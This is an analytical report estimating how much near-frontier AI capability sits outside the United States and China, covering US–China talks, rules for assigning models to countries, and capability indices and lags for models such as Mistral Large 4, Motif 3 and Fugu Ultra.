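# How much near-frontier AI capability lies outside the United States and China

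## Why the share held outside the United States and China matters

Companies based in the United States and China train most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models, so proposals to limit AI across borders often begin with an agreement between those two governments. Such an agreement would not bind other countries. Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and others have their own AI companies and data centres. If the United States and China agreed to limit or slow AI development, the capability held elsewhere would help determine who could continue and how far they would get.

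Before signing an agreement to limit AI development, the United States and China would want to know how close developers elsewhere are to the frontier. If those developers could reach the same capability within a few months, a limit would delay that capability only briefly, and the companies that obeyed it would lose customers to those outside it. If they would need many years, or could not continue without American chips and Chinese models, an agreement between the two countries might be enough for a good while.

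### Models, training compute, chips and weights

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A frontier model is one at or close to the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. GPT-4 was a frontier model when the American company OpenAI released it in March 2023, but a company that built its equal today would be years behind. Which countries count as having frontier models depends on the cut-off chosen for how close to the highest capability a model must be.

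Developers find the weights by training. In the main stage of training a language model, computers predict each next piece of an enormous body of text, measure the error and adjust every weight slightly to improve later predictions. The weights can stay fixed once training ends. Running the model, called inference, means applying those weights to a user's request.

One company can train a model and a company in another country can run it. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, trained GLM 5.3, and Amazon began offering the model on its American cloud service in October 2026. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, business customers can use it there without operating their own machines, and Amazon shares the revenue with Zhipu. A limit on training would apply to Zhipu, while a limit on running powerful models would also apply to Amazon.

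Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of weights by the number of text pieces, or tokens, and then by six. Take an invented model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

AI chips are processors that carry out many of these operations at once. The Nvidia H100, a common yardstick, can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision usual in training, and a real training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, the invented model needs about 174,000 days of work by a single chip. A developer with 10,000 chips would finish in about 17 days, and one with 1,000 chips in just under six months. So a developer with a tenth of the hardware can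 sometimes produce the same model a few months later. But a developer with few chips cannot always reach the frontier by training for longer, because the largest training runs are much bigger than this example and developers also need chips for experiments and for customers.

Running the finished model takes far less hardware than training it. At two bytes per weight, the example model takes up 200 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on one server with eight H100s. A university or ministry that could never have trained such a model could run a copy, though it would need many more servers to offer it to the public.

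The chips need not be in the user's country either. Data centres rent out computing power across borders, which is why the US Commerce Department acted on 16 November 2026 against Chinese firms that rent advanced chips abroad, as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a weaker source because it is an aggregator's summary, lists Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as destinations for which exporters now need licences, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. If that list is right, Washington already has some control over part of the chip supply of third countries, without any treaty.

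After training a model, some developers keep the weights secret and sell access, while others publish them, making it an open-weight model. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that anyone can download, run and modify such a model, and that the original developer then has little power to control or withdraw the copies. Open weights therefore complicate any agreement. A government can order a company to stop training and forbid its next release, but copies already on foreign machines will keep working.

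Xinhua's *APEC meetings in Chengdu promotes AI development, cooperation* (2026) describes a chatbot that helps learners in Bangkok. It is part of a platform run by a foundation in Jakarta, and its answers come from SEA-LION, a family of open-source language models for South-East Asian languages. (Officials and journalists often write "open-source" where "open-weight" would be more exact, since open source in the strict sense also covers the code and, on some definitions, information about the training data.) SEA-LION is not a frontier model, but organisations can build on stronger open models in the same way, so a careful count needs to distinguish what a country has trained from what people there can run on machines they control.

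### Where the US–China talks stand

The US and Chinese governments held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, under President Biden, and then none for more than two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the talks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials had held a first session by 24 September, just before Xi's visit to Washington.

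That visit produced two commitments: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. The White House published them in a fact sheet late on 25 September, and China's Foreign Ministry published its own list the next day. (The American text calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for the whole technology.) Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Even a well-defined channel would only let each side warn the other, and would not stop a training run.

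US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that month would advance the dialogue between the United States and China, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in the written statements after the talks. China's Foreign Ministry wrote more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, and did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report.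 Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 to leave decisions on nuclear weapons to humans, according to the same report, so the idea extends an earlier agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also told NBC that both leaders wanted minimum safeguards but had not discussed what those would be. This remark is important, but the source for it, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), is weak.

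It is uncertain whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate meeting. The Reuters report on AsiaOne and VOA's account describe the leaders' talks but mention no separate session of the dialogue. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies.

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no binding agreement that limits AI development, and neither government seems close to wanting one. At Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Zhao told The Indian Express that when Reuters asked China's Foreign Ministry in September about American calls to slow frontier development, its spokesman criticised "threat narratives" and took no position on any particular mechanism. Zhao also described a gap in China's domestic law that matters for third countries. China's binding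 rules for generative AI apply to companies that provide a service to the public in mainland China, and publishing weights for anyone to download may not clearly count as providing such a service.

Coverage is the share of the relevant developers or capability that an agreement would bind. Such agreements are hypothetical for now, and coverage will depend on their terms, since a ban on large training runs and a duty to report incidents would apply to different people.

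The one recent text on open models that the United States, China and a number of third countries have all endorsed, however, supports open-source AI on certain conditions. Digital ministers of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which has 21 member economies, adopted a statement on digital technology and AI in Chengdu, China, on 23 July 2026. Its fifteenth paragraph encourages members to back open-source AI whose makers provide "strong security assurance" during development and release, with respect for data protection and intellectual property (APEC, 2026). A forum on AI repeated the sentence the next day. The ministers did not define strong security assurance or limit what developers may release. Li Lecheng, the Chinese minister who chaired the meeting, called it the first APEC AI statement to secure ministerial cooperation on open source, according to The News International's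 *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). In the same report, Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, saw the wording as an opening for hesitant governments to test and verify open models before deploying them.

This carries little obligation, because APEC cannot make binding decisions. When its leaders met in November, they only praised its work on AI, as ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) reported from Shenzhen. APEC also excludes the European Union, Britain, India and the Gulf states. Still, the Chengdu sentence favours the spread of open models across borders. If governments act on it, third countries will be able to run more capable models, whatever happens to their ability to train them.

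Some third countries want an active role in international AI governance. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to use Britain's coming G20 presidency to reach an international pact on AI safety at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. The plan would need American and Chinese consent, and few people seem to know what the pact would contain.

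### Why one percentage cannot answer the question

It is hard to give a single number, such as the percentage of world AI that lies outside the United States and China, because the things to be counted behave differently.

The idea of a share fits chips best, because they sit in particular buildings and an analyst can convert different types into a common unit, add them up and divide by the world total. Capability does not add up in this way, since a country with ten mediocre models is no nearer the frontier than a country with one. The useful measure of capability is the gap, in benchmark points or months, between the best model from outside the United States and China and the best model anywhere. Open weights have no fixed total to divide, because downloading a copy in Seoul takes nothing away from the copy in Beijing.

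The measures can also give opposite results for the same country. Suppose, hypothetically, that third countries held 5 per cent of the world's AI chips. A single skilled developer could use those chips for a serious training run, but if they were spread over hundreds of data centres serving banks and telephone companies, they might never produce a worrying model. A much larger share could matter less if American cloud companies owned most of the chips, because those companies would have to obey an American commitment wherever the chips were located. The result can therefore depend heavily on whether chips are assigned to countries by location or by owner.

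Probably the best reason not to dismiss a small share is that it describes capability at one point in time, and could grow if American and Chinese developers agreed to slow down. If they stopped at their present level, a developer one year behind who kept up the old pace would catch up in about a year and might then overtake them.

If the leading AI developers halted, it is doubtful that those behind them would keep advancing at the same pace. Trailing developers learn from the leaders by reading their research, adapting their open-weight models and sometimes training on their models' outputs (distillation). Many also buy American chips, whose sale the US government could block. A halt would remove some of this help, but none has happened yet, so how fast the followers would then move is a matter of judgement.

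Measuring the share held outside the United States and China starts with a cut-off for "near the frontier" and a rule that assigns each model, chip and developer to a country. The next steps are to measure the capability gap, count developers and training runs, identify where chips are and who owns them, and track the spread of open-weight models. Together, these results allow an estimate of how much a US–China agreement would cover.

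## Deciding what counts as near the frontier and which country it belongs to

Reasonable people differ on how close to the frontier a model must be to count and on how to assign models to countries. These choices can halve or double the share credited to countries other than the United States and China.

### Months, index points and FLOP

One way to set the cut-off is by lag, the time between the first model anywhere to reach a level of capability and the first model from a given group of countries to reach it. The level is usually a score on a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Suppose an American model is the first to score 50, in January, and a French model reaches 50 that October. The lag is nine months, so the French model counts as near the frontier under a twelve-month cut-off but not under a six-month one.

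Lag suits questions about time, such as how long it would take others to reach the leaders' level if the leaders halted. But the same lag can represent different gaps in capability. If the frontier rises by 10 index points one year and 20 the next, a model twelve months behind is 10 points short at the end of the first year and 20 at the end of the second. An analyst can know a lag exactly only after the follower has caught up, and until then knows only its minimum length.

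The gap between two models in index points is known as soon as someone has tested both. This measure suits questions about competition, such as whether customers would leave the companies that obeyed a limit. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) says that a gap of 10 or more points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used capability index, has almost always meant a step change in what models can do. By that standard, a 10-point cut-off includes models less than one such step behind the best.

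The people who run these scales revise them, which changes what a cut-off in points means unless earlier scores are corrected. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of open-weight models, uses scores from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Lambert and Brand had to add 59.2 points to every score from before 19 May 2025 because Arena had changed its method.

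When the concern is misuse, models should be counted by what they can do rather than by their distance from the frontier. A model that can help criminals break into a hospital's network in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028, even if it is far behind the best models by then. A fixed score keeps such a model in the count, but a fixed test of the dangerous skill itself would be better.

Developers can estimate the FLOP of a training run before starting it, so a compute threshold is the natural choice for a rule about training. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier developers sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

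Compute thresholds become less reliable over time. Developers learn to get the same capability from less compute, so a strong model can fall below a threshold that once included every strong model. Chips also become cheaper, so ordinary models begin to exceed it.

A count that uses the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would probably leave out Motif 3, which may be the best open model that any third country has trained. The South Korean start-up Motif Technologies released this open-weight model in July 2026, and Kan and colleagues rank it above every other open model from outside China. Motif has fewer than 30 staff and 768 Nvidia B200 chips, each a little over twice as fast as an H100. The compute for the model, including experiments, cost about $15 million at current prices. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the whole cluster would take about five and a half months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and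 about four and a half years to reach 10²⁶. The company was 17 months old when it released the model, so it could have reached the Californian threshold only by renting far more chips.

Lag behind the frontier is probably the best main cut-off for judging a US–China agreement, because much of the agreement's value lies in the time it provides. Twelve months seems reasonable, but any number is a judgement, so a careful analyst would also report results for six and twenty-four months. For misuse, the analyst should also use a fixed capability level.

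### Headquarters, training site, owner and government

Lambert and Brand assign each open model to the region where its developer is headquartered. They call this an "imperfect proxy" because it ignores the nationality of the people who do the work. The rule is popular because a developer's headquarters is easy to look up.

Even so, two entries on their list look wrong by its own criteria. AI21 Labs, a company from Tel Aviv, appears under the United States, and Hugging Face, which has French founders and a head office in New York, appears under Europe. As listed, two of the 24 organisations are neither American nor Chinese, Hugging Face and the French company Mistral. Correcting both entries still leaves two, Mistral and AI21, so the count of organisations is right only by coincidence. The correction would change a count of downloads, because AI21's and Hugging Face's models have very different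 numbers of users. The list also has only three regions, the United States, China and Europe. It has no category for developers from Canada, South Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, so its European share is not the share for all countries outside the United States and China.

One rule assigns a model to the country where the chips that trained it were located. This is useful to a government that wants to inspect a training run or cut its power. But developers seldom publish where they train their models, and Google has spread single training runs across several data centres.

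An ownership rule assigns a model to the country of its developer's shareholders, which is simple for a subsidiary but hard for a start-up with investors in five countries. Kan and colleagues heard that expert reviewers in a South Korean government contest worried that foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad. Kan and colleagues also think Motif may have to leave South Korea to find money and chips. If it did, a headquarters rule would assign its next model to another country, even if the same people built it.

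Finally, a legal-control rule assigns a model to the government that could order its developer to stop. This rule fits the question of coverage best, but it is the hardest to apply because more than one government can have power over the same company.

The country of Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, depends on the rule used. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014 and merged it with an American team, Google Brain, in 2023. The lab still has its head office in London, which would make Gemini British. Its parent company, Alphabet, is Californian, and Lambert and Brand count Google's open models as American. The American label is surely right for deciding which labs a country's commitment would cover, because an American commitment would bind Alphabet and, through it, the London staff. But that label leaves out the large group of people in Britain who know how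 to build a frontier model and could go and work for someone else.

Cohere, a Toronto company, has made a deal with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* presents the deal as a push for European independence from American companies but does not give its terms. The terms hardly affect the total for countries outside the United States and China, since that total includes both Canada and Germany, but they could change a European total considerably. If Cohere took over Aleph Alpha, a rule based on ownership would count Aleph Alpha's models as Canadian, and Europe's measured share would fall even though the deal was supposed to make Europe more independent.

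### Models made from other countries' models

All four rules look at the company that releases a model. The most important part of the model may have come from somewhere else.

In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), in Abu Dhabi, released K2-Think, a reasoning system with 32 billion parameters. *K2-Think* (2025) claims that the system rivals much larger models, especially in mathematics. MBZUAI built it on Qwen2.5, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then trained it further in step-by-step reasoning and added some techniques for getting better answers when the model runs. Producing a base model is the first and usually most expensive stage of training, so Alibaba probably supplied most of the compute behind K2-Think.

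The university has since replaced the Chinese base model with its own. In January 2026, MBZUAI, the Emirati company G42 and the American chip company Cerebras announced a 70-billion-parameter successor built on the university's K2-V2. *K2 Think V2* (MBZUAI, 2026) describes it as the developers' "first fully sovereign reasoning model", which suggests that they did not consider the earlier one fully sovereign.

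South Korea had to settle the same question in public, with government support at stake. Its science ministry runs a contest for national AI models, giving teams chips, data and money and eliminating the weakest at each stage. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), an independent model must be trained end to end from scratch, and no outside licence may limit the country's control of it. The ministry disqualified Naver Cloud under this test in January 2026.

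Naver's offence was limited to its model's video and audio encoders, which came from Alibaba's Qwen family. These are separate networks that turn pictures and sound into numbers for the main language model to process. In a briefing published in translation in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails to* (2026), an official said that outside encoders are common in development, but that Naver had kept the foreign weights frozen and done no training of its own. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and could have swapped them in. Kan and colleagues partly side with Naver, saying the government made the rule clear only after the teams had submitted their models, but the official said that Naver had never asked.

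Another contestant, Upstage, faced a more serious charge. On 1 January Seok-hyun Ko, the head of another AI start-up, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by China's Zhipu AI. His evidence was that some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters were 96.8 per cent similar, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. This is weak evidence because LayerNorm parameters are a small set of scaling factors that usually start at the same value and often stay close together, so they can be similar even in unrelated models. Upstage held a public session the next day and disclosed its training record. The ministry later confirmed that every team except Naver had designed and trained its own model.

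"Designed" needs some qualification, because none of the first five teams presented an entirely independent design, as The Asia Business Daily's *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy* reported. In effect, the ministry let teams borrow designs but not weights. It had also ruled out fine-tuning foreign models, according to Digital Today, a Korean news site.

Drawing the line there makes sense if the aim is to measure production share, the part of capability that a group of countries trained itself. A team that has trained its own weights could probably do it again if foreign companies stopped publishing theirs, while a team that has only fine-tuned Qwen would need another Qwen release to build on.

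An official list of national models is still a poor substitute for a count of capable ones. On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif, which had joined the contest late, and kept Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). Motif had the best benchmark scores of the four, but the experts and the test users rated it lowest.

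Fugu Ultra, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI launched in June 2026, is harder to classify than any of these because it needs foreign models each time it answers a difficult question. Sakana trained a language model to manage other language models, and rewarded it most when its plans led to right answers. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) explains that the manager writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step, it writes a task, picks a model to do it and decides which earlier results that model can see. The models it can pick include Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, all from American companies.

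Sakana AI's launch post, *Sakana Fugu*, claims that Fugu Ultra matches two stronger Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, although neither is among the models it orchestrates. The evidence is thin because Sakana tested Fugu itself and took the other models' scores from Anthropic. Early users were lukewarm, according to The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026). Ethan Mollick, an AI researcher, found it very slow and its results worse than Fable's, though several people liked its code reviews.

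Even if the claim is true, Fugu Ultra scored 73.7 on one software engineering test against 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8, so most of the performance was there before Sakana added anything. It would be fair to credit Japan with the improvement, but not with the whole score.

### Renting and holding

Sakana also advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" in response to a recent US order. On 12 June 2026, ten days before The Decoder reported the launch, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official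 had confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

Anthropic believed the reason was a method of getting round Fable's safeguards, a finding it thought too minor to justify a recall. The dispute lasted 18 days. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that the government allowed some use of Mythos 5 to resume shortly before it ended. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that exports of the two models no longer needed a licence, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July.

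For those 18 days, a company in Tokyo or Toronto could do nothing to restore its access to Fable 5, because Anthropic kept the weights and answered requests over the internet. Holding a model means having a copy of its weights and running it on machines that one controls. A country's possession is the capability that people there can use in this way, regardless of who trained the model.

The distinction reverses the order of two of the hard cases. K2-Think has a Chinese base model, but an Emirati ministry with a copy and a suitable server could keep using it whatever Beijing or Alibaba decided. Fugu Ultra has a Japanese manager model but would lose most of its strength if three American companies cut it off. Sakana says the worker models are replaceable and that it plans to add open models and its own. That helps if one supplier drops out, but if several leave together, as they might under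 a broad American order, the system can be only as good as the models that remain.

Holding a model has its own limits. Running it takes chips, and a holder that keeps its copy on a foreign company's cloud only partly controls it, since that company can end the contract. Licences can also restrict use. Kan and colleagues note that a company earning more than $20 million a year from offering models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, a Chinese developer, before it may serve Moonshot's Kimi K3. Held models also become outdated. If the strongest developers stopped publishing weights, users would keep the models they had but fall behind the frontier as it advanced.

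Foreigners who rent access to American models may be worse off the next time the US government restricts it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A company with these controls could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, and the government would hear fewer complaints from American customers. A similar order to Google would also bar DeepMind's British staff from models they helped build.

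### Ten models under two rules

The table applies two rules to ten models from 2025 and 2026. Under the headquarters rule, a model belongs to the country of the company or university that released it, or of the parent company if there is one. Under the origin-of-weights rule, a model counts for a third country only if it needs no weights that an American or Chinese organisation trained.

| Model | Released by | Headquarters rule | Origin-of-weights rule |
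|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | United States | United States |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | United States | United States |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | United States | United States |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | China | China |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu AI | China | China |
| Fugu Ultra | Sakana AI | Japan | United States |
| K2-Think | MBZUAI | UAE | China |
| K2 Think V2 | MBZUAI | UAE | UAE |
| Naver's contest entry | Naver Cloud | South Korea | China (encoders) |
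| Motif 3 | Motif | South Korea | South Korea |
| **Third-country share** | | **5 of 10 (50%)** | **2 of 10 (20%)** |

The same ten models give a third-country share of 50 per cent under the headquarters rule and 20 per cent under the origin rule, which shows how much the choice of rule matters. Neither figure is an estimate for the world, because the list is deliberately full of awkward cases and has no capability cut-off. A strict cut-off would remove several of the third-country entries. Smaller changes to the rules also move the share. If the headquarters rule used the lab's own head office instead of the parent's, Gemini would count as British and the share would rise to 60 per cent. If the origin rule looked only at the main language model and ignored encoders, Naver would count as a third-country entry again and the share would be 30 per cent.

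If an agreement stopped new training in the United States and China, the origin-of-weights rule would be a better guide to who could continue training than the headquarters rule, which mostly shows who sells AI products.

### Checking a published share

- **Cut-off:** How near the frontier must a model be, in months, points or FLOP, and on what date did the analyst check?
- **Unit:** Is this a share of models, developers, compute, chips or downloads?
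- **Countries:** Does "the rest of the world" include everyone, or only Europe?
- **Attribution:** Which rule assigns the countries? Look up two or three doubtful companies to see whether the analyst followed it.
- **Borrowed weights:** Where do fine-tuned models and systems like Fugu Ultra go?
- **Dependence:** Which of the counted models would still run if an American or Chinese company withdrew its service?
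- **Sensitivity:** How far does the share move under another reasonable rule?

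## Measuring how far behind the best models built elsewhere are

Most comparisons of AI capability between countries use one of two indices. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, publishes the Intelligence Index. Only the ECI lets analysts compare a model from 2023 directly with one from 2026.

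### How the two indices work

The ECI uses a method from school examinations, where examiners sometimes need to compare pupils who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model of capability C should get on a benchmark of difficulty D:

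expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise around that point. For ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, Epoch estimates a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Mistral Medium 3, a French model with an ECI of 134.9, should solve about 10 per cent of the puzzles, and OpenAI's o3, at 146.8, about 57 per cent.

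Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark results alone. An old model doesn't need to be run on new benchmarks, as long as other models have been run on both old and new ones to link them. To fix the scale, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Each of the other scores has a range that should contain the true value with 90 per cent probability. Epoch leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 per cent, because scores near zero or 100 do little to distinguish models.

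Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The tests fall into four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Four tests have the largest weight, at 15 per cent each. One of them, AA-Briefcase, gives models tasks from business projects lasting several weeks. Other AI models judge the results, mostly by comparing two submissions at a time, and Artificial Analysis converts the verdicts into an Elo rating, as in chess. It then subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get the test score. The scale is set so that GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a rating of 1,000, which gives it a score of 25 per cent and adds 3.75 points to its index score.

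An average is easy to follow, but scores from different sets of tests are not comparable. Artificial Analysis changed its set of tests four times between June and October 2026. The Substack writer datamager calls these resets "deliberate choices, not mistakes", which seems fair, since a test that every strong model passes can no longer separate them. By November, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the company had moved its charts of progress over time and by country to a separate Progress Index, which uses the same family of statistical methods as the ECI.

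### Turning a score into a lag

A model's lag is the time between its release and the release of the earliest model anywhere that scored at least as high on the same version of the same index.

Epoch applies this to China every day rather than once per model. It takes the ECI of the best Chinese model on a given day and counts back to when an American model first reached that level. On 11 December 2025, for example, the best Chinese score was 145.3, from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The first American model above that was o3, which OpenAI had released on 16 April, so China was just under eight months behind. The lag had been about five months when Qwen3-Max came out in September, and it grew by a day each day because no Chinese model had beaten Qwen3-Max.

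Chinese models have lagged behind the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch. The newest models in its data are from December 2025, so the average does not cover 2026.

At least one Chinese model has since come closer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on its Intelligence Index when it launched on 16 July 2026. The first model to reach 57 on that version of the index was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had led with 60 since 9 June, so the lag was about five weeks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also says that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", but adds that people increasingly question the reliability of benchmarks. The five-week figure measures only one model on its release day, and Artificial Analysis has since replaced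 that version of the index. Seven months is still the better estimate of the lag over the past three years, but it may be too long for the second half of 2026.

The same procedure works for third countries once the analyst decides whether to count Google DeepMind as American or British. Epoch lists the company's models under both countries in its data, yet it also says that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ECI of any model when Google released it in November 2025, so if it counts as British, the third-country lag that month was zero. The figures below count DeepMind as American because its parent company is American.

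### Mistral Large 4 on two versions of one index

The French company Mistral AI released a preview of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. According to a 6 October headline in Artificial Analysis' *Articles*, the release made France home to the most intelligent model outside the United States and China. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that the model scored 38 on the Intelligence Index, behind open models from four Chinese companies. The leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 on the index, which was then at version 4.3.2.

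Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis replaced that version with version 5. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) reports that the preview fell to 25 while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. AI agents wrote that article from a piece in another French outlet, ActuIA, and nobody read it before publication, so its numbers need checking. Artificial Analysis' own page on the developer's models, *Mistral*, confirms the preview's 25, but Le Fil IA is the only source here for Opus 5.5's 58 on version 5. The *Mistral* page also gives 26 for the finished model at its high effort setting. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) dates the finished model to 5 November.

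The gap between Mistral's best model and Opus 5.5 therefore grew from 20 points to 32 in a month, even though the finished version of Mistral's model scores one point more than the preview on the same tests. The finished version also costs about half as much per task ($2.06 against $4.21).

An older model shows even more clearly how much a score can fall without any change in the model. Mistral Small 4 scored 27 on version 4.0 in March 2026, according to an Artificial Analysis announcement reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 4* now lists its score as 4. Mistral had published the weights, so anyone who downloaded them in March still has the same model.

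The weights in Artificial Analysis' version history show how much of the index changed in October. Four new or harder tests took over exactly half of the total:

- FrontierCode 2.0, which asks for changes to real software projects (15 per cent)
- Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks (15 per cent)
- HLE-Diamond, a revised selection of very hard exam questions (10 per cent)
- the hardest part of a revised physics test, CritPt (10 per cent)

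Mistral's preview lost 13 points overall. If its results on the unchanged half of the index stayed about the same, it must have scored about 26 percentage points lower on the new tests than on the ones they replaced. Opus 5.5 must have scored about the same on the new tests as on the old ones.

Contamination may explain part of this. A test is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data, so the model can remember solutions instead of working them out. Private tests make it harder for models to do this. Le Fil IA reports that 60 per cent of version 5 consists of private tests or tests with secret answers, and that twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points. Developers of open models may have trained for the public tests.

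The increase in private testing is too small to explain the whole drop. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* marks which tests use private data. By weight, these made up about 35 per cent of the old version and 50 per cent of the new one, and FrontierCode accounts for the whole increase. (The 60 per cent also includes CritPt, whose answers are secret.) To lose 13 points through FrontierCode alone, Mistral's model would have had to score almost 90 percentage points lower on it than on the tests it displaced, which is hardly possible for a model that averaged 38. A model that had learned the old tests could also score lower on new public ones, so contamination might account for more of the drop than the private share suggests.

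Part of the drop probably comes from strict marking. FrontierCode gives a model no marks for a task if it fails any essential check. Suppose a task has ten independent checks. A model that passes each one 97 per cent of the time completes 74 per cent of such tasks, while one that passes each check 85 per cent of the time completes only 20 per cent. Long tasks with strict marking can therefore reduce a fairly good model's score to near zero while the best model keeps most of its score.

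Neither version is clearly the better measure. A big gap on version 5 is informative about whether a model can complete long professional tasks without supervision, since a program that fails an essential check may be useless. Version 4.3.2 may be a better guide for someone who only needs help with parts of a task.

### How many months behind Mistral Large 4 is

Estimating the model's lag in months with the lag procedure requires older models' scores on the current version of the index, but Artificial Analysis does not retest every model. Raschka (2026), a gallery of model designs, lists the two versions' index scores separately and enters "N/A" where a model has no version 5 total. The lags below are therefore estimates based on models that appear on more than one version.

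The preview scored 38 on version 4.3.2 on 6 October. Moonshot was among the Chinese companies ahead of it, and its Kimi K3 dates from 16 July, so the lag was at least two and a half months. American models had almost certainly reached that level earlier. GPT-5.5 scored 55 on version 4.1 in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), two points below Kimi K3's later score on the same version, so it would probably have passed 38 on version 4.3.2 as well. GPT-5.5 was already leading the index at the end of April (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026), which makes the lag at least five months. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February, was three points behind GPT-5.5 on version 4.0. If it too would have passed 38, the lag was nearly eight months.

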